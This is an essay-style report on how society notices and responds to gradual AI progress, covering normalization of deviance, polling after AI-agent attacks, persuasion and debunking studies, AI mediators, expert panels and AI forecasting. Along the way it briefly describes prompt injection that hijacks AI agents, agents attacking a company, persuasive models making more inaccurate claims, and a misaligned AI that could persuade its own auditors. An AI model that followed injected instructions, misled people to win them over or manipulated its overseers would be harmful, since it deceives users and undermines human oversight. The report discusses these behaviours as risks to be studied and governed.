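Organizations that watch a danger closely can also get used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for what happened at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from leaking through the joints. The design did not allow for any damage to these seals, but engineers found burnt ones after several flights.

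The space shuttle kept returning safely from flights that damaged its seals, so engineers concluded that the seals had a margin of safety and began to treat such damage as acceptable. They then judged worse damage against this looser standard. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) describes how NASA officials repeatedly approved flights despite the known problem. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

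Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had completed 24 shuttle flights without losing a shuttle. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, NASA would have had a 38% chance of completing 24 in a row safely.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Rehberger is concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system reads. Models cannot reliably resist this, but companies increasingly let them act on untrusted text. Usually nothing goes wrong, and because "it worked last time," companies relax their checks or remove human oversight.

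The comparison fits this everyday use of AI well, since companies know about the weakness and each month without an incident makes it look less serious. It fits the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face less well. OpenAI staff did let tests continue after early warning signs that had caused no visible harm. But NASA's engineers had studied their damaged seals for years, whereas the OpenAI leaders who later handled the attack had not understood the first signs. Their main failure was not noticing the problem, and they had little time to get used to it.

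*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* contrasts Challenger with the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, after which NASA stopped, redesigned the spacecraft and made it easier for staff to raise concerns, despite the race with the Soviet Union. Because that fire killed three astronauts, it is evidence that an organization can change after a disaster. A gradual takeoff requires developers to change earlier, in response to warning signs like the burnt seals found before the Challenger disaster.

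### What the polls found before and after July 2026

*Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports the longest yearly series on American concern about AI. Pew asks people how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Main feeling | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly concern | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
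| Both about equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Mostly excitement | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came in one year, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It then barely changed for three years. Over those three years, the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete grew about 35-fold, even at METR's slower rate.

This could be because people had got used to AI's progress, but there are other explanations. The question is about daily life, where AI may have changed much less than it did in laboratories. Respondents also had to compare their concern with their excitement, so their answers cannot show whether those who were already concerned became more concerned. At least people did not become less worried as AI grew familiar.

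The 2026 survey took place from 22 to 28 June, just before the first disclosures of attacks by AI agents. The most useful comparison for the following months is Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that in October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents.

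If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone would rarely produce a six-point difference. But the incidents are only one possible cause, because the election campaign and disputes over data centres also took place in the ten months between the polls.

Other polls from the autumn found widespread worry. In September, many Americans expected big benefits from AI, but concerns were rising quickly (YouGov, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders). About eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026).

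Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others.

These answers required no sacrifice from respondents, and many people may not have known what to make of the incidents. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) wrote in September that many people he met during a few weeks away from work had heard about the Hugging Face attack but did not know how to interpret it. That is one person's impression, but it resembles the smoke-filled room, where people saw the smoke but were unsure what it meant.

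Concern affected voting most clearly in November's ballot measures, where voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41. Voters worried about loss of control over AI had a harder choice, because few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, and most of the AI groups' advertisements avoided the subject. Public concern did not fade between July and October, but it had little clear effect on who won. These polls came before METR's November findings, so asking the same questions again in 2027 would test whether concern lasts.

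### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Officials can decide in advance what they will do when AI crosses a stated threshold. Grace argues that people can write a cautious rule long before an emergency without looking frightened, and that the rule later gives others a reason to act other than their own fear. In one film she describes, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions and left readily when a person in a vest told them to. A threshold therefore needs a named official with the power to order a response.

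Limits announced in advance, with penalties for exceeding them, seem to have reduced antibiotic use on Danish pig farms, but nobody has tested this with AI.

A public body could also present AI progress as yes-or-no questions, following Liu and colleagues' lake chart. It could report every three months whether an AI agent had completed a month-long project without help, or whether a developer had let AI approve changes to its own training. It would need many questions, because each answer normally changes only once. It should publish the underlying measurements too, so that people can see when a capability is just below a threshold.

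Moore and colleagues' results suggest comparing every new model with models from a fixed date. A description such as "35 times the task length of 2023" shows how far AI has come, whereas "twice as good as the last model" sounds much the same each time.

Both ideas rest on evidence from climate research, where people can feel the weather and scientists agree on how to measure it. But much AI progress happens inside companies, and its measures are more disputed. Researchers could test the first idea cheaply by showing one group a graph of AI task lengths and another the same data as yes-or-no answers, then asking both groups whether they would support a specific limit on AI development.

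## Building shared understanding of AI risk

People who notice that AI is changing may still disagree about what the change means. Societal epistemics, meaning how well a society finds out what is true and agrees on it, matters more when a takeoff lasts years. Governments then have to renew their policies many times, often under new leaders, whereas in a fast takeoff a few people might make one decision.

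If a safety rule comes up for renewal every year and has a 90% chance of surviving each vote, it has about a 43% chance of lasting eight years. Raising the chance to 95% per vote raises the eight-year chance to about 66%. These figures treat the votes as independent, whereas a real rule gains supporters the longer it survives, but small gains in agreement still add up over repeated votes.

AI is also changing how people form beliefs while these decisions are being made. More than a billion people talk to AI systems every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel warns that persuasive AI content could weaken the shared reality that democratic debate needs. Experiments show that AI can substantially change people's beliefs, making them either more or less accurate.

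### What makes AI persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much each change to a model added to its persuasive effect. Post-training is further training after a model has learned from its main body of text.

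| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Different post-training for the same model, GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring messages with voters' personal data had the smallest effect on persuasion, though many people fear that AI will manipulate voters this way. Choosing among a small open-source model's possible replies raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model, so persuasive AI is not limited to the richest companies.

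Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the most persuasive versions were also less accurate. On average, a model made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, it made 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. This works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A rule requiring political chatbots to be accurate might therefore put honest campaigners at little disadvantage. But it would not stop a chatbot from presenting only the true facts that suit its owner, as tobacco companies did with honest studies.

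A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to research the issues in advance. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap, but they drew level only when the AI also had to write at human speed and length. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

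Both studies relied on paid participants, and few people would choose to spend ten minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. But between 36% and 42% of the effect in the 2025 study remained a month later. In the 2026 study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity, so it can change what people do as well as what they say in surveys. The researchers add that a misaligned AI system could use the same skill to persuade the people who audit it.

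### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability can correct mistakes. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their own choosing by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they repeated the test in two experiments with 2,193 American adults, changing one feature at a time to see what mattered. Participants' belief started at about 81 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).

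| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Original version | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| A debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| No facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Original version | 14.6 |
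| One tailored message and no conversation | 11.8 |
| A chat about something else, such as cats and dogs | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so some of the other features may matter a little. The AI also worked on people who distrusted AI, which suggests they were responding to its evidence rather than simply deferring to a machine. Most participants kept their belief in a weaker form. Of those who began on the "true" side of the scale, 17% ended on the "false" side in the first experiment and 23% in the second.

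AI seems to debunk false claims and change political views in much the same way, by giving people more relevant information than another person could. Whether this helps public understanding depends on who instructs the AI. Researchers have also used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories.

Conspiracy theories are also easier to argue against than views about AI risk, because the evidence against them already exists. A chatbot could correct someone who thinks that no AI agent has ever attacked a real company, but it could not settle when superintelligence will arrive, because experts' estimates differ by decades.

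### AI as a mediator

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of AI as a mediator for groups that disagree. Participants wrote their opinions on a question. One language model drafted statements for the whole group, and a second predicted how strongly each participant would endorse each one. The group then criticized the best draft, and the system revised it.

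The test involved 5,734 British residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, a modest advantage over the roughly 50% expected if the statements were equally good. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the discussions left groups less divided, and that after the criticisms the system gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

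The main attraction is that software can serve thousands of groups at once, while a human mediator can serve only one. But *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back, so their attention limits how much they can discuss.

Using AI mediators would be particularly awkward in a public discussion of AI policy. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI-run assembly on AI risk could therefore lose many of the critics it needs to hear. If an AI company owned the mediator, the company would also have an interest in the result. Human mediators, or an open-weight model that critics can inspect, would be safer for this subject.

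### Where the public and AI developers disagree

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked mostly the same questions of American adults and of staff at their own company, Anthropic. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about what it will be able to do in a few years.

| | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
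| Think that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of the work they do now | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say that AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Growth of the US economy in 2030 that the median person's answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth figures come from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. At 5.4% a year, the economy would double in about 13 years, and at 17.1%, in less than four and a half. The typical employee's answers imply growth close to the rate in Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, although his test is about the whole world's economy.

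The two groups reason about jobs in a similar way. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and by a similar amount. This is encouraging, because new measurements can settle a disagreement about the speed of progress more easily than one about values. In its 2024 surveys, Pew Research Center found that AI experts were far more positive about AI than the public, but that both worried about lax government oversight.

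Neither sample is ideal. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, explains that the 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel. The researchers also left out "don't know" answers, which made up 12% to 21% depending on the question, so the 39% who expect a Nobel-level discovery are only about a third of everyone asked. The 1,334 Anthropic employees use the newest models every day, but people who expect little from AI are unlikely to join the company, and employees may profit if it grows.

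People can agree about what AI can do and still differ in how useful they find it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says most people see AI as a cleverer search engine, while many of its builders fear that it could destroy humanity. Differences in how much time AI saves people at work may help explain this gap. To narrow it, officials could show people what the newest systems do in their own line of work, and keep doing so as the systems improve.

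### Two panels of experts

Two international groups of experts try to establish what scientists agree on about AI. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain started the *International AI Safety Report*, and 96 experts wrote its first full edition. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | Britain chose the chair, and governments nominate advisers | The UN General Assembly appoints members for three years |
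| How it treats disagreement | The text describes the main disputes | The panel must document disagreement, and members need not endorse every point |
| How often it publishes | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates | A report every year, with shorter briefs in between |

The UN panel's members control their own text, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. This lets the panel publish faster but gives governments less reason to accept the findings. The General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American vote matters because the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Two American scientists nevertheless serve on the panel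 in a personal capacity.

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

The safety report has influenced at least one law indirectly. The experts who advised California on frontier AI policy used its three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk), and legislators drew on their advice when writing SB 53. The UN panel has had little time to influence anything. Its preliminary findings went to governments in Geneva in July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

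Both bodies could record disagreement more usefully. If a report notes only that members need not endorse every point, a minister cannot tell whether two of them object to a finding or nineteen. They could ask each member for a probability, such as the chance that AI agents will do most AI research by a certain date, and publish the range without names. Yearly reports also go out of date quickly, so the shorter briefs may be more useful.

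### AI forecasters

AI now forecasts about as well as skilled people, so it might help people judge what comes next. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which the forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
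| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Chance could easily explain the latest gap. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI system, so the best individual people are still slightly ahead. People and AI systems also compete together in the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville, who has worked with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI systems held five of the Cup's top ten places in August 2026, including first. He adds that AI has probably matched skilled forecasters on the ForecastBench test.

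These contests use questions whose answers are known within months, but many questions about a takeoff concern later years. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked two AI forecasters how likely Americans were to get half as many respiratory infections by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human expert said 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody can check the answer for years, and all three could share the same mistake.

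AI forecasts on short-term questions are cheap enough to change how governments work. One of Alexander's forecasts took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, an agency could ask 1,000 questions a month for $8,000, such as which new software flaws criminals will exploit, and check the forecasts against what happens. It should use systems from several companies, because officials who all relied on one system would share its errors. It should also be careful with forecasts about AI regulation, because the companies that build these systems have a stake in it.

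### Agreeing on evidence instead of forecasts

Some people object that governments do not need consensus to act. They acted on ozone before the science was settled, and those that waited for agreement about COVID-19 acted too late. Consensus can also be wrong. If a panel had surveyed AI forecasters in October 2026, it would have published dates that several of them moved forward in November. Pressure to agree might also silence a minority that is right. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related criticism of AI mediators by the scholar Volpe, who argues that discussion should not be steered towards consensus.

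These are good reasons not to wait until everyone expects the same future. But people who disagree about the future can still agree on what evidence would justify action. Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance that an AI agent will complete a month-long research project alone by June, and Ben gives 20%. A minister has no idea which of them understands AI better. If the agent succeeds, the minister should think Ana is four times as likely as Ben to be the one who does. If a second, unrelated event to which they gave the same odds also happens, the ratio rises to 16 to 1.

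Ana and Ben can also agree in advance that such a success would trigger a limit on automated AI research. Ben gives up little by agreeing, because he expects the limit will probably never apply. Ana gets a limit in the case she fears. Agreeing on a limit today would be much harder, since Ben would see only its drawbacks.

An agreement like this can still fail. A company that would lose money might deny that its agent had worked alone, so the agreement has to name an independent body to decide. The chosen event might also happen too late to leave time for a response, which is a reason to choose modest events that would happen early.

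Suitable events are harder to find for gradual disempowerment, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure a society's loss of influence. The two expert panels could propose measures now, such as the share of benefit claims that officials decide without AI, and ask governments how low each could fall before they would step in.
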